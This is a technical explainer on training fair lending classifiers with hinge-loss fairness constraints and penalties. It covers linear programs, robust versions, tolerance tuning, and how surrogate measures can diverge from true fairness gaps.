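The simplest remedy is to make the fairness term linear, as Donini et al. and Zafar et al. do. The difference between two linear functions is linear, so its absolute value is convex. Williamson and Menon observe that this linearity is crucial to keeping the problem convex.

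A limit on an absolute gap is two limits with opposite signs, so a curved surrogate that makes one convex makes the other concave. The only methods for such mixed problems are heuristics that find local solutions. *Fairness-aware Classification* therefore uses two surrogates, one convex and one concave. H needs only one surrogate because it has a separate sum for each direction.

Williamson and Menon take a third approach. They keep the hinge loss, or any other convex loss, and change how the groups' average losses combine into one number. The combining function must be convex. It must also be monotone, which means the total can't go down when a group's loss goes up. Together these conditions guarantee that the objective is convex in the weights.

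They write that an objective based on the standard deviation of the group losses, which for two groups means the absolute gap, fails their convexity condition. But the absolute difference between two numbers is a convex function of those numbers. The objective can instead fail monotonicity, because if it weights the gap heavily enough, making the better-off group worse off can improve the total.

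The average loss plus a penalty on the hinge-loss gap therefore stays convex as long as the penalty's weight is no larger than the smaller group's share of the data. In the example with one person in each group, adding half the gap to the average loss gives 1, 1 and 1 at w = 0, 1 and 2, which is consistent with convexity. Adding the whole gap gives 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so the sum is no longer convex. If one group makes up only 10% of the data, the limit on the weight is 0.1, even though a lender may most need a strong penalty in that case.

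### The link with conditional value at risk

In finance, value at risk is the loss that a portfolio exceeds only in a small share of cases, such as the worst 5%. Conditional value at risk is the average loss in those cases. Wang and colleagues prove that minimising the average hinge loss is the same as replacing value at risk with conditional value at risk in the problem of minimising errors.

A person's margin, Y f(x), is negative when the classifier makes a mistake. Minimising the error rate means finding the smallest share t of people such that everyone outside the worst t has a positive margin, which is a condition on value at risk. A stricter condition requires the average margin within the worst t to be positive, so that people narrowly classified correctly offset the mistakes. Wang and colleagues show that the smallest t any classifier can achieve under this stricter condition equals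 the smallest average hinge loss.

The lender's eight margins, from worst to best, are −0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Two are negative, so the error rate is 0.25. The worst four average 0, so t is 0.5 in the stricter version. The average hinge loss is 0.5625. Doubling every score lowers it to 0.5, which is the lowest value any rescaling can give.

The hinge loss can therefore be interpreted as a cautious count that includes the mistakes plus enough of the least secure correct decisions to cancel them out. The theorem covers only the accuracy part of training and does not similarly support H as a measure of unfairness.

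Williamson and Menon apply conditional value at risk to groups instead of individuals. Their objective is the average loss of the worst-off groups, and α, between 0 and 1, controls how many groups it includes. When α is near 0, the objective is the ordinary average over groups, and when α is near 1, it is the loss of the worst-off group alone. With two groups of equal size, the objective equals the average loss plus a multiple of the gap between their losses. The multiple rises from 0 to 0.5 as α goes from 0 to 0.5 and then stays at 0.5, so it never exceeds the safe limit.

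### Whether the size of a score matters to fairness

The hinge loss is also arguably a better measure of unfairness than a count of errors, because it reflects near misses and the size of errors. Suppose the lender approves every good payer, but those in group 1 all score 2 and those in group 0 all score 0.1. The equal opportunity gap is 0, but a slightly stricter cut-off would reject all the good payers in group 0 and none in group 1. The hinge-loss gap among these applicants is 0.9, which gives some warning of this.

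The objection is that people experience only the decisions. Applicants who score −0.1 and −5 both go without a loan, and there is no reason to think that the hinge loss measures how much worse off the second one is. Williamson and Menon say that the loss should ideally capture everything that matters in the problem apart from fairness. A lender that chose the hinge loss because it is easy to optimise has not met that condition. Doubling all the scores of the original eight applicants also changes no decisions, yet it reduces the hinge-loss gap from 0.125 to 0.

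*Fairness-aware Classification* favors judging fairness by a classifier's decisions, and describes established notions such as demographic parity as what "people really care about". The paper gives two examples with a surrogate based on the average signed distance from the decision boundary. In the first, the surrogate gap is 0 but the true gap in approval rates is 0.25. In the second, the surrogate gap is 0.5 but the true gap is 0, so a strict limit on the surrogate would reject a classifier that approves both groups equally often.

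The objection is weaker when the score itself affects people, for instance if the lender uses it to set interest rates. Even then, the difference in interest rates would measure the disparity more directly than the hinge loss. Near misses matter most when the cut-off may move or the data contain errors, and a lender can test for that by recomputing the true gaps at several cut-offs.

The argument from near misses also doesn't support H. H is lower when every good payer scores 0.1 than when they all score 2, even though a score of 2 makes them much safer from a change in the cut-off. The argument supports the hinge-loss gap instead, but that gap is not convex, and the case for easy training supports H.

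## Training a classifier under a hinge constraint

A lender that wants to train with H takes these steps:

1. Choose which true gap to limit, and how large it may be.
2. Choose the hinge version of that gap.
3. Write down the objective, usually the average hinge loss, and a constraint that keeps the hinge measure at or below a tolerance.
4. Solve the resulting program.
5. Calculate the accuracy and the true gap on people left out of training, and repeat with other settings.
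6. Retrain with the best settings and test the classifier on new people.

The tolerance limits the hinge measure, but the lender cares about the true gap. Only step 5 connects the two.

### The gap, its hinge version and the objective

The rewriting that produced H works for each of the common gaps. H₁ and H₀ keep the same form, averaging the first function over one group and the second over the other.

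| True gap to limit | First function | Second function | People counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | (1 + f)+ | (1 − f)+ | label +1 |
| False positive rate | (1 + f)+ | (1 − f)+ | label −1 |
| Demographic parity | (1 + f)+ | (1 − f)+ | everyone |
| Error rate | (1 − Y f)+ | (1 + Y f)+ | everyone |

Equalised odds requires the first two rows. The quantity in the last row counts mistakes in one group and correct decisions in the other, and it is convex, unlike the hinge-loss gap.

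The average hinge loss is a poor objective when one label is rare. Suppose only a quarter of applicants would repay. A classifier with weights of 0 and a constant of −1 refuses everyone, and its average hinge loss is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, compared with 1 for a classifier that scores everyone 0. The classifier that refuses everyone also has an H of 1, the lowest possible value, so a solver working under a tight tolerance may return a classifier close to this one. The equal opportunity gap would then be 0 only because nobody gets a loan.

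Song and colleagues ran into this problem before adding any fairness term. Only 6.7% of the 150,000 borrowers in their data had the positive label, a serious delinquency, and an ordinary support vector machine flagged none of those borrowers. When they weighted a missed delinquency four times as heavily as a false alarm, the false negative rate fell from 100% to 64%. Wang and colleagues, in the 2024 journal version of their paper, suggest a balanced hinge loss, which gives the two labels equal weight however rare one of them is. The program below remains linear with either change.

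### The linear program for H

Person i has score fᵢ = w·xᵢ + b and label yᵢ. The number of people is N, and the tolerance is ζ (zeta). The unknowns are the weights w, the constant b and two sets of auxiliary variables.

The first set has one variable tᵢ for each person's hinge loss. Each tᵢ must be at least 0 and at least 1 − yᵢfᵢ, and minimising the average of the tᵢ makes each one equal to the larger of its two bounds.

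The second set has one variable uᵢ for each person with label +1, which stands for approval. It must be at least 0 and at least 1 + fᵢ. (The yes/no program called this variable λ, but λ is also the usual name for a penalty weight.)

H also needs a stand-in for refusal, (1 − f)+. For a person with label +1 this is the same as the hinge loss, so t can do both jobs. Wang and colleagues use a separate variable, which gives the same classifier. The full program is:

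minimise (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, subject to

- tᵢ ≥ 0 and tᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢfᵢ, for every person
- uᵢ ≥ 0 and uᵢ ≥ 1 + fᵢ, for every person with label +1
- average u in group 1 + average t in group 0 − 1 ≤ ζ
- average u in group 0 + average t in group 1 − 1 ≤ ζ

The averages in the last two lines cover only people with label +1. For the lender's eight applicants and two features, the program has 15 unknowns: two weights, the constant, eight t variables and four u variables. For the lender's current classifier, the left side of the third line is 2.0 + 1.0 − 1 = 2.0, so a tolerance of 1.1 rules it out.

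A classifier that scores everyone 0 satisfies every constraint whenever ζ is at least 1, so if the solver reports no solution, the likely cause is a mistake in the code or a tolerance below 1. The u variables don't appear in the objective, so they can be larger than necessary when the limits are loose. The lender should therefore calculate H from the final scores, not from u.

The published experiments use general-purpose software. Wang and colleagues wrote their optimization problems in CVXPY, a Python package for stating convex problems, and solved them with MOSEK in 2021 and Gurobi in 2024. Kim and colleagues trained with PyTorch, a library for neural networks.

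### Guarding against small shifts in people's features

A classifier that satisfies the constraint on the training data may violate it on slightly different people. The robust version by Wang and colleagues therefore assumes that each person's features could differ from the record by up to a distance ρ (rho), called the radius. The classifier must satisfy the constraint under the worst such shifts, and training minimizes the average hinge loss under the shifts that are worst for accuracy. The "Wasserstein" distance in the paper's title measures how far apart two populations are. The version used here is the furthest that any one person has to move to turn one population into the other.

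If every feature can change by up to ρ, a linear classifier's score can change by at most ρ times the sum of the absolute weights. With weights of 0.5 on income and −1 on missed payments, and ρ = 0.1, this worst case is 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15. An applicant who scores 1.5 would score 1.35 if income were 0.1 lower and missed payments 0.1 higher.

The sum of the absolute weights is the dual norm for this way of measuring a shift. Other measures have other dual norms. If ρ limits the total change across all features, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, and if ρ limits the straight-line distance, it is the ordinary length of the weight vector. Writing r for ρ times the dual norm, the program changes in two places:

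- tᵢ ≥ 1 − yᵢfᵢ + r
- uᵢ ≥ 1 + fᵢ + r

The program stays linear for the first two measures. For the sum of absolute weights, the lender adds one variable per weight, constrained to be at least the weight and at least its negative, and uses the sum of these variables in r. With straight-line distance, the program becomes a second-order cone program, which is also convex. The extra term adds almost no time. On 1,000 people from the Adult data, both versions took about 0.15 seconds.

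For the lender's current classifier, a radius of 0.1 raises the average hinge loss from 0.5625 to about 0.66 and H from 2.0 to 2.3. H rises by 2r because both of its averages go up by r. The proof that H is at least 1 then gives a stronger condition for the robust version:

|m1 − m0| + 2r ≤ ζ − 1

Here m1 and m0 are again the mean scores of the positives in each group. The radius uses up part of the tolerance and limits the size of the weights, so a tolerance of 1.1 is much stricter at a large radius than at a small one. With ζ = 1.1 and ρ = 0.05, the values in the paper's timing tests, the dual norm can't exceed 1. With the same ζ and ρ = 5, the largest radius the paper tried, it can't exceed 0.01.

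The same radius also represents different amounts of change in different features. For the lender, a radius of 0.1 is 1,000 in income but a tenth of a missed payment, which can't occur. Putting the features on comparable scales first makes the radius more meaningful.

The robust version doesn't guarantee fairness on new data. It assumes that the share of people with each combination of group and label is exactly the same as in the training data, and Wang and colleagues note that the usual statistical guarantees don't hold unless this is true. They describe a version without this assumption, which is slower to solve.

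### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance must be at least 1. Wang and colleagues used 1.1 on real data and tried five values from 1.2 to 1.4 on synthetic data. None of these values can be converted into a true gap, because H depends on the scale of the scores. If the lender divides every score by ten, H falls from 2.0 to 1.1, but no decision changes and the true gap is still 0.5.

The 2024 version gives a better way to choose the tolerance. The lender first trains a classifier without a fairness constraint and calculates both its true gap and its H. If the true gap is acceptable, no constraint is necessary. Otherwise, the lender sets the tolerance to that classifier's H and lowers it gradually, checking the results until the classifier is fair enough.

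That version also limits only H₁, the part of H that represents an advantage for group 1, so the program has one fairness limit instead of two. Group 1 is the privileged group, defined as the one with the higher true positive rate under the unconstrained classifier. H₁ can be below 1 only if the good payers in group 0 have a higher mean score than those in group 1. For a tolerance of 0.8, the difference must be at least 0.2.

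In the 2024 tests on real data, the tolerance was half the unconstrained classifier's hinge value. If that value is 2.0, the tolerance is 1.0, and the mean score in group 1 can be no higher than in group 0. If it is 1.6, the tolerance is 0.8, and the mean score in group 1 must be lower than in group 0. The less unfair the unconstrained classifier is, the more strongly the constraint pushes scores in favour of group 0.

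Wang and colleagues prove that if a classifier's one-sided measure, H₁, is at most 0.1, its true advantage for group 1 is also at most 0.1. To keep H₁ that low, the classifier must give good payers in group 0 a mean score at least 0.9 higher than good payers in group 1, which is impossible if the features carry no information about the group. Even when it is possible, the guarantee doesn't limit the advantage for group 0, so the classifier could approve all of group 0's good payers and none of group 1's. For a lender that wants similar true positive rates, the two-sided program with a tolerance chosen on validation data is safer.

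### Tuning and retraining

In their 2021 tests on real data, Wang and colleagues kept the tolerance at 1.1 and tuned only the radius. They trained on 200 people, used the rest of the training set for validation, and tried 40 radii between 0.005 and 5. After repeating this five times with different splits, they averaged the results and chose the radius with the highest value of

accuracy − 0.5 × true gap

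They then retrained on another random draw of 300 people, measured accuracy and the true gap on the test set, and repeated the retraining and testing 100 times.

The rule uses the true gap, so it corrects for some of the weaknesses of H. It also fixes the trade-off between accuracy and the gap: a classifier with 80% accuracy and a gap of 0.10 scores 0.75, the same as one with 76% accuracy and a gap of 0.02. The weight of 0.5 has no mathematical justification. A lender that has already decided on a maximum gap, say 0.05, can instead choose the most accurate classifier within that limit.

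The lender can tune both the tolerance and the radius by trying a grid of values. It should try the whole grid rather than stop at the first drop in the gap, because a lower tolerance doesn't always produce a smaller true gap.

### Penalties instead of constraints

The alternative to a constraint is to add the hinge measure to the objective with a weight λ:

minimise average hinge loss + λ × H

To use a penalty instead of a constraint, the lender replaces ζ in the linear program with a new variable h and adds λh to the objective. The penalty sets how much accuracy the lender will give up for each unit of reduction in H, whereas a constraint limits measured unfairness regardless of how much accuracy is lost.

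Because the loss and H are both convex, every tolerance above 1 has a matching λ for which the constrained classifier is also a best solution to the penalised problem. But that solution may be one of many that tie, and a solver may return a different one. Suppose the lender can only multiply its current scores by a factor. These are the results for different penalties:

| λ | Best factor | H |
|---|---|---|
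| below 0.0625 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.0625 to 0.4375 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 0.4375 to 0.75 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| above 0.75 | 0 | 1 |

No range of λ gives an H of 1.1. At exactly λ = 0.75, every factor from 0 to 0.4 is equally good, and the solution jumps as λ crosses that value. Setting the tolerance to 1.1 gives a factor of 0.1 directly. When the program is linear, a constraint therefore gives finer control than λ does.

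A penalty has the advantage of working with ordinary gradient methods, including for neural networks. Kim and colleagues add hinge versions of the demographic parity gap or the error-rate gap to the cross-entropy loss, and train both linear models and networks with one hidden layer. They set a limit on the true gap, which is easier to interpret than the hinge penalty, and then choose λ so that the trained classifier meets that limit.

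The right λ may depend on which loss is used for accuracy. Song and colleagues used a linear fairness penalty for equal opportunity on their credit data. The gap almost vanished at λ = 0.9 with the hinge loss for accuracy, but at about 0.4 with the logistic loss. With the hinge loss, the gap grew again once λ went above about 1.1. They picked these values from the same predictions they used to report the gaps, so the gaps on new borrowers would probably be somewhat larger.

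### Using the group only in training

In the linear program, a person's group determines only which average their t and u go into. The finished classifier consists of w and b, so it can score applicants whose group the lender doesn't know.

If the lender may use the group at decision time, it can add A as another feature, which amounts to setting a different cut-off for each group. In the example, adding 1 to every score in group 0 gives the two groups identical scores. All four true gaps become 0, and the lender still makes two mistakes in total. H falls only from 2.0 to 1.25, so even this classifier would exceed a tolerance of 1.1 unless the lender also shrank the scores. Wang and colleagues note, however, that the law may forbid decisions based on a sensitive attribute, such as age in lending.

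Taskesen, Kuhn and colleagues (2020) note in *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* that a classifier that can't use group membership directly can still infer it from features such as hair length. Song and colleagues' formulas for the best possible classifiers show that fairness training can rely on the same correlations to help the disadvantaged group.

Suppose the groups are equally large and the lender normally approves anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. The lender then adds a demographic parity penalty of λ = 0.2 against group 1's advantage. If the classifier can use group membership, the required chance of repaying becomes 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. If it can't, the required chance depends on how likely the applicant is to belong to group 1, given the other features. Someone with an 80% chance of being in group 1 needs a 56% chance of repaying,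 even if that person belongs to group 0.

### More than two groups

Wang and colleagues define H for two groups. With more than two, the lender can write one fairness limit for each ordered pair of groups, which makes 20 limits for five groups. The program needs no additional t or u variables, because each person's values appear in several limits. Some averages may cover only a few people, which is a harder problem because one unusual score can then determine whether the classifier satisfies the constraint.

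A single penalty for all groups is simpler. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, take the difference between each group's mean score and the overall mean, multiply it by the group's share of the population, square the result and add up the squares. This penalty is convex and needs only running totals, so they can update the classifier one record at a time. But squaring the shares gives small groups very little weight. The same difference in mean score counts 100 times as much for a group with 50% of the population as for one with 5%.

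Shi and colleagues calculate the true gap by subtracting the lowest group approval rate from the highest, which treats small and large groups alike. They calculate it separately from the penalty and warn that reducing the penalty does not necessarily reduce the gap.

### Unreliable group and label records

A few wrong records can reverse the apparent direction of unfairness. Suppose the lender's records had swapped the groups of two good payers, the one recorded in group 1 who scores 0.5 and the one recorded in group 0 who scores −0.5. The true positive rates would then actually be 0.5 in group 1 and 1 in group 0, so the classifier would favour group 0, not group 1. Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues study the consequences of relying on such records without allowing for errors in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups*.

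The robust program can allow for errors in group or label by treating a change to either as another kind of shift, with its own size. In the 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues, changing either one counts as a shift of 0.5. A radius below 0.5 therefore allows no such changes, while a radius of 0.6 allows one change and a further shift of 0.1 in the person's features. A second setting, γ (gamma), limits the share of records that can change, and the tests used values from 0 to 5%. The hinge version is still a linear program, but with more variables and constraints.

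The robust program protects against scattered errors better than against systematic ones. It keeps the number of people with each combination of group and label fixed, so every change must be offset by others. If past discrimination led the lender to record many good payers in group 0 as defaulters, the true number of good payers in that group would be higher than the records show. The program excludes that possibility, however large the radius.

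## When a small hinge value hides a large gap

If a lender scores every good payer in group 1 at 0.05 and every good payer in group 0 at −0.05, the mean scores differ by only 0.1, so H is 1.1. But the lender approves every good payer in group 1 and none in group 0, so the equal opportunity gap is 1, the largest possible.

### Shrinking every score

Dividing all eight applicants' scores by ten changes no decision, but it lowers every hinge measure of unfairness, not only H.

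| Quantity | Original scores | Scores × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Demographic parity gap | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Hinge-loss gap | 0.125 | 0 |
| Hinge demographic parity gap | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Average hinge loss | 0.5625 | 0.925 |

After the change, every score lies between −1 and 1, so the hinge loss is 1 − Y f(x) and a group's average hinge loss is 1 minus its average margin. In this example the average margin is 0.075 in both groups, so the hinge-loss gap is zero. The gap doesn't usually disappear completely, but once all the scores are in this range, shrinking them further reduces the hinge-loss gap and the hinge demographic parity gap in proportion. H falls towards 1 in the same way.

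Only the accuracy term penalises shrinking the scores. The average hinge loss rises from 0.5625 to 0.925, and it approaches 1 as the scores approach 0. A solver working under a tolerance of 1.1 therefore shrinks the scores no more than it has to. Putting less weight on a feature that separates the groups may be a better option, and it could also reduce the true gap. But the solver makes whichever change raises the average hinge loss least, whether or not that change makes the decisions fairer.

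A convex measure that ignores the scale of the scores gives every linear classifier the same value. Shrinking a classifier's weights and constant towards 0 changes only the scale of its scores, so the measure stays the same all the way down. A convex function of the weights has no jumps, so the classifier that scores everyone 0 must also get that value. This holds for every starting classifier, so all of them get the same value. Setting a minimum size for the weights doesn't help either, because the set of allowed weights would not be convex. After training, convexity no longer matters, so the lender can put two classifiers on the same scale before comparing their hinge values.

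### One extreme score

Raising one applicant's score to 3.5 closed the hinge demographic parity gap in the eight-person example, and one score can do the same in a much larger group. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, each scoring either 0.5 or −0.5. The lender approves 60 people in group 1 and 30 in group 0. The averages of (1 + f)+ are 1.1 and 0.8, so the hinge demographic parity gap is 0.3, the same as the true gap.

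If one of the approved applicants in group 0 scores 30.5 instead of 0.5, the average for group 0 rises to 1.1 and the hinge gap falls to 0. With the lender's original weights, someone who earns 630,000 and has missed no payments would score 30.5. One person in a group of 100 can change the approval rate by at most 0.01 but can move the hinge average without limit.

With H, a very high score can't hide a gap in this way. The demographic parity version of H only falls from 1.3 to 1.295 in this example, because the part that measures group 1's advantage uses (1 − f)+ for group 0, which can't go below 0 however high the score is. But a very high score can cause a false alarm. If the same applicant scored 130.5, H would rise to 2.0 with no change in any decision.

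Even with less extreme scores, H can be small when the gap is large. Suppose each group has 100 good payers. In group 1, 99 of them score 0.01 and one scores −0.99. In group 0, the signs are reversed. Both means are 0 and every score is between −1 and 1, so H is exactly 1, the lowest value it can take. The true positive rate is 0.99 in group 1 and 0.01 in group 0.

In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) looked for unusually large scores in real data by training logistic classifiers and drawing box plots of people's signed distances from the decision boundary. The outliers made up 7.61% of people in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank Marketing, a dataset about selling deposit accounts by telephone. Almost all of them were on the positive side, where (1 + f)+ has no upper limit, whereas any score below −1 counts as 0.

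### Minimising a loss and limiting a gap

The average hinge loss can also be far from the error rate, but minimising it is a sound way to look for an accurate classifier.

The reason is easiest to see for one set of features at a time. Let p be the chance that an applicant with those features would repay. At a score t between −1 and 1, the expected hinge loss is

p(1 − t) + (1 − p)(1 + t) = 1 + (1 − 2p)t

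If p is above 0.5, the expected hinge loss falls as t rises from −1 to 1, so the best score is 1. If p is below 0.5, the best score is −1. The classifier therefore approves the people who are more likely than not to repay, which also minimizes errors. This property, called Fisher consistency, assumes that the lender knows the whole population and can choose any score for any set of features.

When p is 0.7, the lowest expected hinge loss is 0.6, although the chance of an error is only 0.3. This mismatch does no harm in training for accuracy, because the lender uses only the sign of the best score. But a fairness tolerance limits the value of the measure itself, so the mismatch determines which classifiers the lender may use. Shrinking the scores towards 0 makes the accuracy loss worse but makes the fairness measure look better.

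Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, define fairness consistency, the property that a fairness constraint would need. Training is fairness-consistent if, for any δ above zero, the probability that the true gap is at most the tolerance plus δ approaches 1 as the training sample grows. They point out that the hinge loss's good record on accuracy doesn't guarantee this property, because the surrogate constraint may not become equivalent to the true one even with unlimited data.

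For example, suppose the lender's only feature is the applicant's neighbourhood. Everyone in group 1 lives in one neighbourhood, coded x = 1, and everyone in group 0 lives in another, coded x = −1. The groups are the same size, and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 would repay. The classifier is f = wx, with no constant.

For w between 0 and 1, the average hinge loss is 1 − 0.6w and H is 1 + 2w. Training makes w as large as the tolerance on H allows, which is 0.05 when the tolerance is 1.1. Everyone in group 1 then scores 0.05 and gets a loan, while everyone in group 0 scores −0.05 and does not, so the equal opportunity gap is 1. A bigger sample wouldn't shrink the gap, because these figures already describe the whole population. A tolerance of 0.1 on the true gap would allow only w = 0, which treats both neighbourhoods alike.

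### Which classifiers the surrogate allows

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg criticised surrogate constraints in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (2020). As Yao and colleagues summarise the problem, even perfectly satisfying such a constraint does not guarantee demographic parity. Kim, Ohn and colleagues trace this to the difference between the set of classifiers that the true constraint allows and the set that the surrogate allows.

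The lender may have chosen the wrong tolerance, and a better one might make the two sets match. Kim, Ohn and colleagues tested this on artificial data with two features. They used linear classifiers without a constant and checked a 200 by 200 grid of weight pairs, with each weight between −2 and 2. For each tolerance on the true measure, they found the pairs that satisfied it, then looked for the hinge tolerance that came closest to allowing the same pairs.

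They measured the mismatch with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Even with the best hinge tolerance, the mismatch grew as the true tolerance rose towards 0.3, roughly the level of the best classifier without a constraint. The mismatch stayed small for their own surrogate, a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 just above the threshold.

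This test measured a form of individual fairness rather than a gap between groups, by counting how often two people's outcomes differed by clearly more than their features did. The paper reports the same pattern for the demographic parity gap in an appendix. The comparison also covers every classifier the constraint allows, whereas training picks only one. A poor match therefore shows that the hinge constraint can exclude good classifiers or admit unfair ones, but not how often training picks an unfair one.

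### How far the surrogate is from the true gap

Yao and colleagues give an exact formula for the distance between the true demographic parity gap and a surrogate that subtracts one group average from another. The formula subtracts the surrogate's value for each person from that person's decision, coded as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal. It then averages these differences within each group and subtracts group 0's average from group 1's.

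For the lender's eight applicants and the surrogate (1 + f)+, the averages are −0.625 in group 1 and −0.375 in group 0. The difference, −0.25, equals the true gap of 0.5 minus the hinge gap of 0.75. The surrogate can therefore be wrong for every applicant and still give the right gap, if its average error is the same in both groups. This is unlikely when only one group has extreme scores.

The same paper has a bound for the sigmoid, an S-shaped function of the score that rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the sigmoid is within γ of 1 for everyone the classifier approves and within γ of 0 for everyone it refuses. If the surrogate gap is at most ε, then according to the theorem

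true gap ≤ ε/2 + γ

The factor of a half is a mistake for this kind of sigmoid. Suppose the sigmoid is 0.99 for every approval and 0.01 for every refusal, and the lender approves everyone in group 1 and half of group 0. The true gap is 0.5 and the surrogate gap is 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so the bound would be 0.245 + 0.01 = 0.255. The proof assumes a surrogate that is symmetric around 0 and runs from −1 to 1, which makes the surrogate gap about twice as large. For a sigmoid that runs from 0 to 1, the correct version is

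true gap ≤ ε + 2γ

This gives 0.51 in the example.

A second theorem allows for k people who are too close to the threshold to meet the condition. It adds k/2 × (1/n₁ + 1/n₀) to the bound, where n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes. This term is also valid for the ordinary sigmoid. It is larger when one group is small. Bank Marketing has 39,210 people in one age group and 1,978 in the other, so 100 exceptions would add about 0.027. With the same total split equally, 100 exceptions would add about 0.005.

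No useful version of this bound exists for the hinge. An applicant who scores −0.01 is refused, but (1 + f)+ is 0.99, almost the value for an approval at the threshold. Shrinking the scores moves every refused applicant towards this point, so the error per person can be close to 1. The gap can't exceed 1 anyway, so a bound that allows for an error of 1 doesn't restrict it further. A steep sigmoid avoids this problem, but it has the same flat stretches that make true gaps hard to use in training.

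### When a fairness penalty leads to the right decisions

Unlike the critics, Song and colleagues start with a lender that has already decided how much accuracy to trade for fairness. They ask whether training with surrogates leads to the same decisions as the exact trade-off would.

The exact trade-off is a combined risk with two parts. The first is a weighted error rate, in which a false negative costs 1 − α and a false positive costs α. The second treats the decision as a guess about the person's group, with an approval counting as a guess of group 1. It is the weighted error rate of those guesses, with a cost of 1 − β for refusing someone in group 1 and β for approving someone in group 0. The combined risk is

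weighted error about the label − λ × weighted error about the group

Because of the minus sign, decisions that predict group membership poorly lower the risk. If β is group 1's share of the population, the second part amounts to a penalty on group 1's approval rate minus group 0's. This penalty is negative when group 0 has the higher approval rate, which lowers the risk.

Let p again be the chance that someone with given features would repay, and let q be the chance that the person belongs to group 1. The best decision is to approve if

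p > α + λ(q − β)

Surrogate training replaces both error rates with functions of the score. Song and colleagues call the result consistent if, for every combination of p and q except those exactly on the cut-off, the best score has the same sign as the best decision. For demographic parity, they reduce this to three conditions on slopes at a score of 0. Write a₊ and a₋ for the slopes of the accuracy loss for positive and negative labels, and g₁ and g₀ for the slopes of the fairness surrogate for groups 1 and 0. The conditions are:

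1. a₊ < a₋
2. a₊ − a₋ = g₁ − g₀
3. αa₊ + (1 − α)a₋ = λ(βg₁ + (1 − β)g₀)

The first condition means that raising a score helps more, or hurts less, when the label is positive. The third condition puts the cut-off in the right place for an applicant with p = α and q = β. Both have close counterparts in the theory of accuracy alone.

The second condition is new, and it ensures that λ has the same effect in training as in the exact trade-off. The ordinary hinge loss has slopes of −1 and 1, a difference of −2. Suppose a lender combines it with a linear fairness surrogate whose slopes are −0.5 and 0.5, a difference of −1. In the earlier example with λ = 0.2 and a classifier that knows each applicant's group, the correct cut-offs were 60% in group 1 and 40% in group 0. Training with these losses would instead give 55% and 45%, as if λ were 0.1. Halving the hinge loss makes the two differences equal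 and restores the correct cut-offs.

The three conditions are necessary and sufficient when the surrogate risk is strictly convex in the score and bounded below. The paper also shows that, with logistic loss for accuracy and a linear fairness surrogate, the excess in the combined risk is at most the square root of half the excess in the surrogate risk. If training gets within 0.02 of the best surrogate risk, the true combined risk is therefore within 0.1 of its best value.

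### The limit on λ

If λ is too large, the surrogate risk may have no lower bound. A linear fairness surrogate has a constant slope, however extreme the score becomes. The logistic loss slopes the opposite way, but its steepness is limited. If the fairness term is steeper than that limit, the risk keeps falling as the score moves away from 0, and no score minimizes it.

For the logistic and linear pair, the limit for an applicant is p/(q − β) when q is above β and (1 − p)/(β − q) when q is below β. The limit for the whole population is the lowest of these values. If the groups are equally large, an applicant with a 10% chance of repaying and a 90% chance of being in group 1 has a limit of 0.1/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.25. Setting λ to 0.3 exceeds that limit, so a lower score for this applicant is always better, whether it falls from −10 to −100 or from −100 to −1,000.

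This applicant should be refused in any case, so an extreme negative score does no harm on its own. But a linear classifier can't change one person's score alone, because the weights that push this score down also change everyone else's.

A single unusual applicant can determine the limit on λ. In a simulation with two features, Song and colleagues restricted each feature to values between −6 and 6, which gave a limit of about 1.18. Without that restriction, the limit would have been 0. The excess in the combined risk stayed small below the limit and rose steeply above it. A loss that grows faster than a straight line in both directions can avoid the problem. With exponential loss for accuracy and a linear fairness surrogate, there is no limit on λ.

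### Using the hinge for both accuracy and fairness

The paper's hinge example uses a linear function for fairness, but the case with a hinge for both accuracy and fairness can be worked out directly. The accuracy losses are (1 − α)(1 − t)+ for a positive label and α(1 + t)+ for a negative one. The fairness surrogates are (1 − β)(1 − t)+ for group 1 and β(1 + t)+ for group 0. These satisfy all three slope conditions, but the theorem doesn't cover them because the hinge isn't strictly convex.

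For an applicant with given p and q, collecting the terms gives a surrogate risk of

R(1 − t)+ + G(1 + t)+

where

R = (1 − α)p − λ(1 − β)q

G = α(1 − p) − λβ(1 − q)

R is the net cost of refusing the loan in the exact trade-off, and G is the net cost of granting it. The best decision is therefore to approve when R is larger than G. The surrogate risk consists of three straight lines:

| Score t | Surrogate risk | Slope |
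|---|---|---|
| −1 or less | R(1 − t) | −R |
| between −1 and 1 | R + G + (G − R)t | G − R |
| 1 or more | G(1 + t) | G |

The risk falls without bound as t rises if G is negative, and as t decreases if R is negative, so it has a lower bound exactly when neither is negative. In that case, if R is larger than G, the middle line slopes down and the risk is lowest at t = 1. If G is larger, the risk is lowest at t = −1. The best score therefore has the same sign as R − G, which is the sign of the best decision. Song and colleagues' pair that uses a logistic loss in both places has a lower bound under the same two conditions.

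When R is larger than G, the surrogate risk is 2G at t = 1 and R + G at t = 0, the best non-positive score. Choosing the wrong side therefore raises the surrogate risk by at least R − G, which is exactly how much the wrong decision raises the combined risk. So the excess combined risk is at most the excess surrogate risk, with no square root in the bound.

The price is a stricter limit on λ. For the applicant with p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, with α and β both 0.5, the limits are:

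| Accuracy loss | Fairness surrogate | Largest λ |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | linear | 0.25 |
| Hinge, halved | linear | 0.125 |
| Hinge, halved | hinge, halved | 0.11 |

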